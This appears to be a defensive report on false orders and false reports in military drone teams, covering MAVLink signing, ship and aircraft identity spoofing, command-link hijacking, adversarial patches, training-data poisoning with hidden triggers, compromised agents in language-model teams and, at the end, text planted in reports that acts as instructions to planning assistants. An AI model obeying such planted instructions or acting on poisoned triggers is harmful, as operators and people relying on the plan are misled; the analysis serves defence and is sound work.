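The drone must store a new number only after the code has matched. Otherwise anyone could send a fake message with a very high number, and the drone would reject every later genuine order as old. MAVLink's rules forbid storing the number from a message whose code does not match. They use a timestamp as the running number, counted in steps of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015, and it must rise with every message on a link. The receiver also discards messages with timestamps more than a minute behind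 its own clock.

An adversary may also hold back a genuine order and deliver it late. The order still passes all three checks if no newer message has arrived. The timestamp limits the delay, but a minute is a long time for a flight order when the patrol has only five seconds to notice a false one. Designers can add an expiry time to orders that become dangerous with age.

With a shared key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this because the station signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the drones check the signature with a public key that can't create one. Capturing a drone therefore doesn't let an adversary sign as the station. The drones still need a trustworthy way to learn which public key is the station's, and the signatures are longer. A common type takes 64 bytes, compared with 13 for MAVLink's whole signature block.

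With either kind of key, messages must be protected all the way from the operator's station to the autopilot. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated drone that received its orders over a 5G mobile network, with an adversary in control of one base station. 5G encrypts the radio link only as far as the base station, so the adversary could change the destination there and pass the order on. The drone followed the adversary's route while the operator's session looked normal. Encrypting the next stretch of the network made no difference, because the adversary altered the order before that encryption began. MAVLink signing blocked the altered orders, and orders took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive with or without signing. The test used scripts in place of a real autopilot and no radio hardware, so the timings may differ in flight, but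 5G's radio encryption would still end at the base station.

### Ships and aircraft that broadcast their identity

Ships use AIS (Automatic Identification System) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio to avoid collisions. ADS-B does much the same for aircraft. Strangers must be able to read both kinds of message, and neither includes proof of who sent it. A public-key signature would leave the messages readable, but a standard ADS-B message is only 14 bytes long, so a 64-byte signature would be more than four times the size of the message. Countries would also have to agree on who issues the keys and then replace a lot of equipment.

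In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Both ships were still in port, visible on a live webcam. According to TWZ, a defence news site, the tracks came within two nautical miles of the base, some 180 miles from the real ships. TWZ later reported a similar false track for an American destroyer.

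Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* gives the most thorough account of such tracks. Its analyst, Bjorn Bergman, started with nine Swedish warships. The Swedish Navy had confirmed that their AIS positions in February 2021 were false. He found a pattern in the less visible parts of their AIS messages and searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, had stretches of track with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

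Bergman confirmed 15 of these, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same time as the tracks. None of the images showed the ship where the suspect track put it. The aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships should have appeared in one image of the sea off Ireland, but none did. When the same 15 vessels had normal tracks, the images did show a ship in the right place, which rules out the possibility that the images simply missed ships.

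These were false-origin messages, but perhaps nobody sent them by radio. Receivers on land reported the suspect positions, but satellites never did. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, reported one near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away, although such receivers normally reach up to about 60 miles. Tracking sites accept data from outside contributors, and someone running simulated yacht races had already fed invented yachts into one. Global Fishing Watch suspects that similar software produced these false tracks but does not know how they got into the data. Todd Humphreys wrote in a note from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021) that sending them by radio would also have been easy. A false radio signal can appear on the displays of nearby ships, whereas a false entry in a data feed reaches only the people and software that use the feed. A military fusion system that takes in commercial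 tracking data is exposed to both false signals and false entries.

RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* links this kind of AIS spoofing to Russian electronic warfare, though it offers only a guess at the motive. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected a warning to the two crews. Global Fishing Watch does not say who was responsible, and the tracks it suspects are false include those of two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. A few days after the false track, HMS Defender did sail through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS at the time, probably to show that its passage was innocent, but after the false tracks an AIS record alone could not prove where a warship had been.

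### Borrowed and invented identities in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan appeared to slip past the US naval blockade of Iran's ports. Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg report, lists reasons to doubt that the ship existed. It had no earlier voyages and no IMO number, the registration number a ship keeps for its working life. Its name means "line breaker". The tracking service MarineTraffic found no matching ship on satellite images of its position and concluded that the signal was spoofed. Euronews published *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) on 22 November, but the next day the signal still went on to show the tanker passing the blockade, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz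 Traffic* (2026).

An earlier case in the same strait involved a real ship. *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil* (Tahir, 2026) describes a vessel that broadcast the identity of the Jamal, which had gone to the scrapyard the year before. Arsenio Longo, founder of the analysis firm Huax, concluded that the vessel had unloaded oil off Oman between 21 and 23 March 2026, because it reported floating higher in the water afterwards. This is plausible, but that report came from the same AIS transmissions as the false name, so it was not an independent check.

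China has done something similar with a large military drone. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters analysis of at least 23 flights since August 2025, mostly over the South China Sea, on which the drone broadcast the registration codes of other aircraft, including a British Typhoon fighter and a Belarusian cargo plane. On 18 November the real cargo plane took off near Belarus while the drone was flying under its code, so a simple search for one identity in two places would have exposed the drone. The analysts and diplomats Reuters interviewed doubted that the false codes would fully deceive military radars, but thought they could waste time in a conflict. Liu, in the South China Morning Post, reported China's claim that US military aircraft had also used false civilian identities, at least 100 times in one year.

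Keys tied to registered identities would make all three of these deceptions much harder, but would not stop ships from sending false data under their own identities. In September 2026, the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese research vessel of spoofing its location near Taiwan, according to gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026). The Insider's *Танкеры «теневого флота» в Черном море массово подделывают данные о своем местоположении*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes at least 12 sanctioned tankers that kept broadcasting the same position while travelling hundreds of kilometres. Six of them broadcast two positions at once, apparently to protect themselves from attack.

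False positions may be the larger problem. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports 280,123 AIS spoofing incidents. In about 70 per cent, a ship broadcast a fixed false location, and in about 27 per cent, an invalid or implausible identity number. Daily incidents rose from under 200 in mid-2024 to regularly over 400 in 2026. Pole Star sells ship-tracking services and decides what counts as an incident, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

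### Systems that ask for proof

A crew deciding whether to fire on an approaching aircraft can't rely on a broadcast name. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded answer. In Mode 5, NATO's current standard, the coding depends on secret keys and the time, so an answer recorded one day won't work the next.

A correct answer shows that the aircraft carries valid keys, but a missing one shows very little, because the aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed.

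Military data links such as Link 16 encrypt their traffic with keys that participants load in advance, which keeps outsiders from inserting messages. But when many participants share a key, the key proves only that a message came from inside the network, not which member sent it.

| System | Proof of sender | Who can imitate a sender | Weakness to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | None | Anyone with a suitable transmitter or access to a data feed | Identity and position may both be false |
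| ADS-B | None | Anyone with a suitable transmitter | Identity and position may both be false |
| Mode 5 IFF | Answer computed from secret keys and the time | Someone with the current keys | A friend with a fault looks unidentified |
| Military data link | Keys loaded before the mission | Someone with the network's keys | One member may be able to pose as another |
| Signed MAVLink | Code computed with a shared key | Someone with the same key | Often switched off, and some messages are exempt |

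### Taking over the command link

An adversary hijacks a drone by taking over its command link, so that the drone follows the adversary's commands as if they came from its operator. A drone that receives false navigation signals still follows its own operator's commands, but carries them out in the wrong place.

In Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones*, Thomas Withington says that some countries may already be able to hijack military drones but don't want to discuss it publicly. Attackers would have to obtain the system's code, understand it and make the drone do what they want, which he calls "fiendishly challenging". He thinks AI could speed up this work, although the advantage might last only until the owner patched the software. His one possible example is Iran's unproven claim that it used false GPS signals against an RQ-170. Because that claim concerns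 GPS rather than the command link, it would be weak evidence that an attacker had taken over the link.

A drone is much easier to hijack if it uses an open message format without signing. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) argues that an adversary within radio range could pose as the ground station, redirect the vehicle and hide the takeover with forged status messages, but it leaves simulations of such attacks to future work. On 31 March 2026, the US vulnerability database published a notice about missing authentication in the PX4 autopilot (NVD, *CVE-2026-1579*, 2026). The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same notice rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-1579*, 2026). Without signing, anyone with access to the link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on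 the autopilot.

PX4 has built-in message signing, but its *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that signing is off by default and that changing the setting does not turn it on until someone also loads a key. Until then, the autopilot accepts every message. A unit that has only changed the setting may believe its drones are protected, so units should send each drone an unsigned order on the ground and confirm that the drone rejects it.

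These notices document a weakness, not an attack on a military drone. A drone that turns away unexpectedly may have been hijacked, received false navigation signals, or lost its link and started for home. If investigators recover the drone, a log of the orders it accepted would help them determine which happened.

### Orders in a commander's voice

People also receive orders from senders they cannot see. In October 1943, British operators began imitating German ground controllers over the radio to give night fighter crews false instructions. The operators needed fluent German and a convincing manner, but no recording of a particular controller. Software can now copy a particular person's voice from recordings, and senior commanders often speak in public, where they can be recorded.

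In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site that appeared to show President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude and public, and he quickly denied it. A cloned voice on a unit's own radio network would instead reach a few people who might have seconds to decide. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such radio incidents secret, so public reports are not a reliable measure of how often they happen.

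A caller may also be genuine but have no right to give the order. On 28 February 2026, Iranian authorities told ships over Channel 16, the open maritime calling channel, that the Strait of Hormuz was closed. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Tries to Intimidate Shipping With Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that UK Maritime Trade Operations, which advises merchant ships, said such calls were not an authorised way to close the strait. By 1 March three vessels had been struck, so a captain who dismissed the call as unauthorised would still have needed to take the danger seriously.

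Challenge-and-reply procedures test whether a caller holds a secret, however familiar the voice sounds. Suppose someone who sounds like the convoy commander tells the patrol's operator to clear the north track. The operator reads out an unused pair of letters from a printed table that changes daily, and the caller must answer with the matching reply from their own copy. An imitator without the table has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing a one-letter reply and 1 in 676 for a two-letter reply. The operator crosses out the pair after use so that anyone listening cannot reuse the reply.

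An adversary can defeat a challenge by calling the real commander at the same time, passing the challenge on and repeating the reply. The operator is safer ending the call, ringing back on a channel the unit already knows, and then reading the order back in full. This takes time. The patrol's table allows five minutes to report a flooded road, and the voice call to the neighbouring unit takes four of them. A 20-second challenge would leave 40 seconds. An imitator will probably claim that there is no time for the procedure, so commanders should make clear beforehand that a junior operator may challenge anyone, including them.

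### What it costs to use keys

Someone has to load the keys onto the devices. PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so an adversary can't replace the key by radio, but a technician has to connect to every drone. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that its setup command sends the key to the vehicle in plain text, so the connection must already be secure. If each drone talks only to the station, four drones need four keys. If every pair of devices needs its own key, the station and four drones need 10, and a group of 50 devices needs 1,225. With public keys, 50 devices need 50 key pairs, but each device must be able to recognise the others' public keys.

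The main reason not to use one key for the whole fleet is that a device may be captured. PX4 stores its key on a memory card, and anyone who holds the card can read it. If all four drones shared that key, the loss of one would let the adversary command the other three. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) states that MAVLink 2 requires every device in a network to share a key, but MAVLink's own specification allows developers to store several keys and use a different one for each connection. MAVLink's standard software libraries support one key per link, so giving each of the patrol's drones a separate key is possible but may require extra programming.

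Replay protection can also fail when a drone restarts. Most crews switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, and PX4 then usually goes back to the time at which someone last loaded a key. Until the drone gets the correct time from satellites or from a newer genuine message, it may accept an order that an adversary recorded the day before. A wrong clock can also make a drone reject genuine orders, as happened when Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock back to 2020. Loading a new key before each day's flying makes old recordings useless, but crews then have to handle keys more often.

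Older equipment may be unable to check a code. The first version of MAVLink has no authentication, and Hayden and colleagues describe securing the individual devices on older military platforms as slow and costly. A unit can place a small gateway in front of an old device to check its messages, but the cable between the two remains unprotected.

Allied forces have to agree on how to recognise each other's messages. An ally that holds a shared key can also forge messages with it, and one careless unit on their side can expose the key. Public keys reduce this risk because each country can keep its private keys to itself and share only the public keys others need to check its messages. Within the patrol, the same approach would improve the flooded-road report. At present, headquarters' login proves only who forwarded the report. If the neighbouring unit signed the original text and headquarters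 passed it on unchanged, the station could check who wrote it and that the wording was the same.

Authentication added no visible delay in the 5G test, but replay protection can lose genuine messages, because when two arrive in the wrong order, the receiver discards the older one. In *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a discussion among ArduPilot developers, one participant wanted the autopilot always to discard such messages, but thought a ground station might log them, pass them on or put them back in order.

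The autopilot should reject unsigned orders, because it cannot judge them and a false one can cause the loss of the drone. But if drone 2's key becomes corrupted and the station silently discards its unsigned report of "truck on bridge", the convoy may drive into danger. The MAVLink documentation suggests that a station could still show the position of a lost vehicle with a corrupted key, under an "untrusted" icon. The patrol could do the same with sightings, provided that the fusion software and planning assistant do not treat them as verified.

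Exceptions to message signing need regular review. PX4 always accepts unsigned nearby-aircraft reports and collision warnings, even in its strictest mode, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. This is a reasonable safety decision, but if a drone avoids traffic automatically, a false report of a nearby aircraft might divert it without anyone sending a false order. The patrol should list these messages in its table with "none" under proof of sender.

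### When the genuine sender is wrong

*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) considers a ground station that sends harmless-looking but damaging messages, perhaps because a disgruntled employee is running it. The station's keys are valid, so the code on every message matches. The paper proposes software that checks each message against formal rules for what may be sent and when. This can stop orders that break the rules, but it may miss a valid order to search the wrong bridge.

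The same limit applies to honest senders, such as drone 2 when it photographs the wrong bridge. A green tick marked "verified" beside its message "bridge clear" could lead the operator to believe that the bridge is clear. The label "From drone 2, unchanged" would be more accurate, and the operator would still need to ask whether another source has seen the bridge.

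## False reports from genuine sensors and team members

Suppose drone 2 is over the correct bridge and sends "bridge clear" while a truck is standing on the bridge. The message passes every authentication check. Either something at the bridge has misled the drone's camera and image model, or an adversary controls the drone and has chosen what it reports.

The operator receives the same message whether drone 2's sensor was misled or the drone itself is compromised. If the sensor was misled, the drone is wrong about the bridge, but its other messages are as reliable as before. If the drone is compromised, everything it has sent since the adversary took control is in doubt.

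### Decoys, printed patterns and poisoned data

An image model turns a picture into scores. During training, software adjusts millions of numbers in the model until pictures that people have labelled "truck" produce a high truck score. The drone reports a truck whenever that score passes a threshold the designers chose. The score depends on whatever features separated trucks from everything else in the training pictures, and a person might use quite different features to recognise a truck.

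A good decoy copies the features that both people and models rely on, so an analyst looking at the picture may make the same mistake as the software. An adversarial pattern fools only the model. A person would still see a truck, perhaps with an odd sticker on its roof, while the model's score for the truck drops below the detection threshold.

Armed forces have worried about this for years. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made a picture that anyone would call an airliner but leading software labelled a pig. Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the US Air Force, complained that such software has to choose a label even for something new, and doesn't show when it was forced to choose.

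Data poisoning happens before the drone flies. An adversary gets false or wrongly labelled pictures into the training data, and the finished model contains the error. If this lowers overall accuracy, ordinary testing will probably reveal it. A subtler attack trains the model to miss trucks only when they carry a particular mark, so tests without marked trucks won't reveal the problem.

An adversary may not need access to the data to poison it. Simpson points out in The Forge that nobody has real data from future wars, so developers have to simulate much of it from their beliefs about the enemy. An enemy who deceives them in peacetime can lead them to poison their own data. Simpson also warns that if a model keeps learning in use, an adversary can repeat a suspicious activity until the model classes it as normal. A team can avoid this by freezing the model between approved updates, though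 the model then adapts more slowly to real changes.

### How far laboratory results carry over

Many studies of adversarial patterns add them to photographs digitally. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) also printed one. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles from above, with and without the decal, indoors and on a driveway, in three kinds of lighting. The distances corresponded to flying heights of about 12 to 49 m. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of their simulations, the decal never made the detector miss the vehicle.

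The decal failed all 21 times, but it may still work sometimes. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹. This is 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent, so the test cannot rule out a lower rate, including the 12.1 per cent that the researchers found in simulation. The 13.3 per cent limit may itself be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. Counting each pose as one test raises the limit to about 35 per cent. The researchers say that nobody should apply their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

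Their simulations give a better idea of when a pattern might work. Against a model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel, the decal succeeded in 69.1 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 m but only 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 m. It succeeded in 28.9 per cent of cases when the camera looked almost straight down and in none beyond 60 degrees from vertical. Lighting mattered less, with success rates ranging from 10.8 to 17.4 per cent. Height matters because the camera blurs details smaller than about a pixel, so a higher drone with a longer lens could again pick up both the truck and the pattern.

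Detectors that draw a box around each vehicle were hard to mislead even in simulation. The decal succeeded in 2.9 to 6.8 per cent of cases, and an ordinary marking of the same size succeeded half to nine tenths as often. A test without such a comparison can make a pattern look much more effective than it is.

Demonstrations on a single picture also overstate an attack's effect. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to one image with no printing limits, the model lost 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern. An adversary who prints a decal for a truck does not know which picture the drone will take, so the pattern has to work on more than one. When a pattern had to work on many vehicles, heights and placements, the model lost only 6.5 per cent.

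An older study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), tested printed patches on and around real cars, filmed from about 40 m up. Roof patches reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. They also worked on moving cars, where confidence fell to 29 and 34 per cent of normal. From a drone at 60 m, over a different site, confidence fell to between 21 and 75 per cent of normal, depending on the car and the light. These figures measure confidence, not how often the detector missed the car, and the detector was an early one by today's standards.

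*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares those outdoor results with new digital tests. Its table of physical results credits the 2021 study and lists the same numbers of video frames, so it is not a second outdoor test. In the digital tests, strips around a car cut the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent and a roof patch cut it by 72.6 per cent. Outdoors, the roof patch did better than the strips, perhaps because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground have to stay lined up with it.

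Simulated weather such as fog, rain and snow weakened both patches slightly, to 78.0 and 64.1 per cent. But it also lowered the detector's standard accuracy score on pictures without a patch from 56.2 to 34.2, so bad weather does not protect the defender. Similarly, *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes clothing to hide soldiers from drones, notes that changes in light due to weather, time and terrain make it hard to keep camouflage patterns effective.

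For the patrol, an ordinary decoy or a tarpaulin over the truck is probably a greater danger than a printed pattern, since neither depends on which image model the drone uses. If the operator suspects a printed pattern, a second pass at a slant is a simple check. Recording scores just below the reporting threshold would also help. In the successful attacks on a box detector that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, which was too low for the software to report a vehicle but still some evidence of one.

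### One false report among four

Now suppose the cameras are fine but an adversary controls drone 4. All four drones report how far an object lies from the bridge. Three place it at 98, 100 and 102 m, and drone 4 reports 400 m. These numbers are illustrative. The mean is

(98 + 100 + 102 + 400) ÷ 4 = 175 m,

a place where no drone has reported anything. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, lies halfway between 100 and 102, at 101 m. If drone 4 had reported 4,000 m, the mean would have risen to 1,075 m and the median would still be 101 m. This is the idea behind robust averaging, which limits how far a few false values can pull the result.

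The median fails once half the reports are false. If the adversary also controls the drone that reported 102 m and makes it report 400 m too, the two middle values are 100 m and 400 m, so the median is 250 m. An adversary who controls more than half the reports can put the median anywhere.

Even a single false report can distort the median if the honest reports are scattered. If the honest drones had reported 60, 100 and 140 m, drone 4 could have moved the median from 100 to 120 m. If false satellite signals had shifted every honest report by 60 m, the median would have shifted too.

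More often, only one drone in the patrol has seen the bridge, so the median is that drone's report, even if it is false. A report that disagrees with the others may also be right. Drone 4 might have found a second truck 400 m away, so the station should first work out which reports describe the same object, and refer the outlier to the operator instead of deleting it. The method also assumes one report per drone. If the drones shared a key, drone 4 could send three reports under different names and outvote the others.

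So far the ground station has collected the reports and calculated a single answer. If the link to the station fails, the drones have to agree among themselves, which is harder because a compromised drone can send each of the others a different report. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that when messages are unsigned, a group with f faulty members needs at least 3f + 1 members in total to reach agreement, so a team needs at least four drones to tolerate one faulty drone.

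Three drones are not enough because a reliable drone can't identify which of the other two is sending false reports. If drone 3 reports "truck" to drone 1, but drone 2 relays drone 3's report as "clear", drone 1 receives the same messages whether drone 3 sent conflicting reports or drone 2 changed the one it received. With four drones, each can pass on the reports it received and take the majority, and one drone sending false reports can no longer make the reliable drones reach different answers. The patrol has exactly four drones, so if it lost one, it could not tolerate false reports from another.

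Messages authenticated with a shared key, as in MAVLink, count as unsigned here because drone 2 could have forged drone 3's message. With public-key signatures, drone 2 could forward drone 3's signed message and expose the contradiction. Smaller teams can then reach agreement if messages arrive within a known time. The agreed answer can still be wrong, since four honest drones can all mistake a decoy for a real target.

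### A simulated perimeter with one false reporter

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) tested how false reports affect teams of language models. In their simulation, four defenders protect a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. A language model chooses a task for each defender and intruder once a second, and conventional software flies the vehicle. An intruder that enters the region counts as a breach.

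The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work. In the commander team, one defender's model assigns all the tasks. In the consensus team, the defenders bid for tasks and a fixed auction procedure settles conflicts. In the independent team, each defender takes the task it values most, even if another is already doing it. Each team played from 30 starting positions, with both numbers of intruders and under five network conditions, for a total of 900 episodes across the three teams.

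In one condition, a defender other than the commander was compromised. As soon as it saw an intruder, it began reporting the intruder's position as 10 units (100 m on the suggested scale) closer to the side the intruders came from. It still reported speed, identity and time of observation correctly. The models' instructions were unchanged, so they did their normal job with a false position.

| Team | Breach rate without false reports, four conditions | Change with false reports, compared with a perfect network | 95% interval for the change |
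|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 32% | +12 points | −4 to +27 |
| Consensus | 15% | +5 points | −6 to +16 |
| Independent | 29% | +3 points | −14 to +21 |

The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes, and its team had the largest rise in breaches. A single decision-maker could plausibly spread a false fact to the whole team. But the intervals for all three teams' rises include zero, so the experiment does not establish that false reports harmed any team or that one design resists them better. The auction clearly reduced breaches in general, but there is little reason to think it helps a team resist false reports, because the independent team had no auction and its breaches rose least.

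Using a more capable model made a clearer difference. With false reports, the commander team had 22 breaches in 60 episodes using Google's low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4 using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team had more breaches without false reports (8) than with them, which shows how much chance can affect results from 60 episodes.

None of the teams had a defence against contradictory reports. A defender kept whichever report of an intruder had the latest observation time. The intruders could fly at most about 2.8 units a second, so a jump of 10 units between reports a second apart was impossible. A simple rule could have flagged such jumps whenever true and false reports of the same intruder alternated. It would have missed the false reports if only the compromised defender could see the intruder, because a track that is always 10 units off looks smooth.

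Defending the simulated perimeter is also much easier than defending a real one. The terrain is flat, the sensors make no errors, and defenders always know where their teammates are. The simulation pauses while the models answer, but real intruders would keep flying during that time, which was a median of 2.0 seconds for the cheaper model and 5.7 seconds for the other. The false reporter used one fixed lie and made no attempt to avoid detection.

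In a smaller test with five episodes per team, Ullah and colleagues gave the models a picture of each object in the air, then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. Two of the four photographs showed the bird in somebody's hand. As commander, GPT-6.1 Sol left intruders without a pursuer in 61 per cent of its decisions, up from 16 per cent before the change. In the consensus team, where it had wide freedom to set its own bids, the figure rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

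Adding one sentence to the prompt warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds reduced these figures to 25 and 0 per cent. The cheaper model, as commander, still dropped 42 per cent. The models saw reference photographs and not views from a moving camera, so these rates are a poor guide to how well real disguises would work. A warning also helps only if somebody has thought of the disguise beforehand.

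### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Most useful against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Different sensor types | A pattern or decoy made for one sensor | A decoy that matches both sensors; a compromised drone that sends both readings |
| Robust averaging | A minority of false values | False values from half the team; an error that all members share |
| Reputation scores | A member that is often wrong | A member that stays honest until one important report |
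| Physical plausibility checks | Impossible speeds, jumps and positions | A false report that obeys the laws of physics |

Combining sensor types is the best defence against attacks that mislead a camera. Bruce Draper of DARPA, the US defence research agency, recommended it in the 2020 account by Reim, suggesting the addition of radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A printed pattern does not change the truck's shape or its radar echo. The fusion software should show the operator when the sensors disagree, because the disagreement is the most useful fact and averaging "truck" with "no truck" hides it. Draper also suggested adversarial training, which adds examples of expected attacks to the training data and so helps mainly against those attacks.

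Adding sensors to a drone does little if the drone is compromised, because its software could falsify all of their readings. Another drone then has to check its reports, and robust averaging helps with this.

Reputation scores reduce the weight given to reports from members that have often been wrong. Suppose the station scores each drone as (confirmed reports + 1) ÷ (checked reports + 2). After 48 checked reports, all of them confirmed, drone 4 has a score of 49 ÷ 50 = 0.98. It then sends a deliberately false report about the bridge, which the station discovers too late. The score drops only to 49 ÷ 51 = 0.96. A drone that reports accurately may also lose points when it is the only one to detect something. Reputation scores are therefore useful for finding faulty equipment but give little protection against an adversary who can build up a good score before sending a false report.

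Plausibility checks are quick, need little computing power, and work even when a report has only one source. They belong in ordinary software. In the bird test, the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation could, and a fixed speed limit would have caught every intruder that did. The models received every object's speed, and four of the five teams were less likely to dismiss these fast intruders than slower ones, but those four still dropped or downgraded 10 to 56 per cent of them.

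Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that generative models can now invent physically consistent sensor readings, so plausibility alone will not be enough to show that a reading is genuine. They argue that safety-critical systems should not rely on detectors for the final decision, partly because false alarms can do harm and partly because checks take time. They give the example of a protection relay in a power grid, which works in cycles of 4 milliseconds and cannot wait 15 to 20 seconds for a check on a recording. They put more trust in records of where data came from and in physical evidence that is hard to forge.

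A compromised member can also get others to act for it. Hatami and colleagues describe an agent that gains indirect access to tools by handing a task to a better-connected agent. In the patrol, drone 1 cannot give drone 3 orders, but it can falsely report a truck on the north track, and the planning assistant may then propose sending drone 3 there. Designers should limit how much one member's reports can influence the rest of the team's actions without confirmation from another member.

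### Checks that fail together

Suppose each of three drones misses a certain decoy 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of cases. If they run the same image model and the decoy exploits a flaw in it, all three may miss it in 10 per cent of cases, in which case their agreement gives the operator no more protection than a single drone's report.

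Partial overlap in the drones' misses is nearly as bad. Suppose half of each drone's misses come from a flaw that makes all three miss at once. The team then misses the decoy in slightly over 5 per cent of cases, and adding a fourth drone with the same flaw would hardly change that. Replacing one of the three with a drone that lacks the flaw would help far more. These numbers are illustrative. A team seldom knows how often its checks fail together until it tests them on the same decoys.

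Using different image models can reduce the overlap in their errors. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, which was run only once, a decal designed for one model beat an ordinary marking by 15.2 percentage points on that model and by 3.2 points on a closely related one. However, the same images can fool models from different suppliers, as the bird pictures did with models from Google and OpenAI. Two models may also have learned from the same public photographs, so one poisoned collection could affect both. A test set drawn from that collection would not reveal the problem.

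Shared data can also enter during the flight by routes other than satellite signals. If drone 3 repeats a report from drone 2, fusion software can count one sighting as two. In Ullah and colleagues' simulation, reports passed between defenders kept the original observer's name and the time of observation. The patrol's reports should do the same so that the station counts a repeated sighting only once.

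In the table of trusted messages, the check for "bridge clear" is a view from another drone. If that drone has the same camera and image model as drone 2, a decoy or pattern that misled drone 2 is likely to mislead it too. The check would be more independent if the other drone had a heat camera, or if an operator looked at the picture and not just its label.

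## False instructions to language-model assistants

A false text report can mislead the patrol's planning assistant about the bridge, just as it could mislead a person. A report can also contain text that acts as an instruction to the assistant, and the harm may then spread well beyond the report's subject.

### Military use in 2026

The best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a US military platform for commercial language models that opened in December 2025. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, this version is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million staff have used the platform. GenAI.mil also supports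 over 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by searching files or sending messages.

Operational use is harder to document. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the US military used tools from the AI company Anthropic to plan its raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and that planners were still using them in the Middle East after the Pentagon had declared them a supply-chain risk. Anthropic learned about the raid only afterwards, and a company official said it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, and that the Pentagon has moved from experiments with decision support to wider operational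 use, including in Iran. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a Palantir app that uses a language model.

Other projects are plans or trials. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) names the companies, but the agreements are not evidence that anyone is using the products. In July, agents that help with the paperwork for approving new software were still being piloted.

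### Why the model has no firm boundary

A language model receives one long sequence of words and word fragments, and repeatedly predicts what comes next. For a patrol's assistant, this sequence contains the designers' standing rules, the operator's question and the text of the reports. Software places markers between the parts, and training makes the model more likely to follow the rules and the operator than the reports, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model processes reports and orders in the same calculation, and the reports have to influence its answer, because a report of a flooded road should change the plan.

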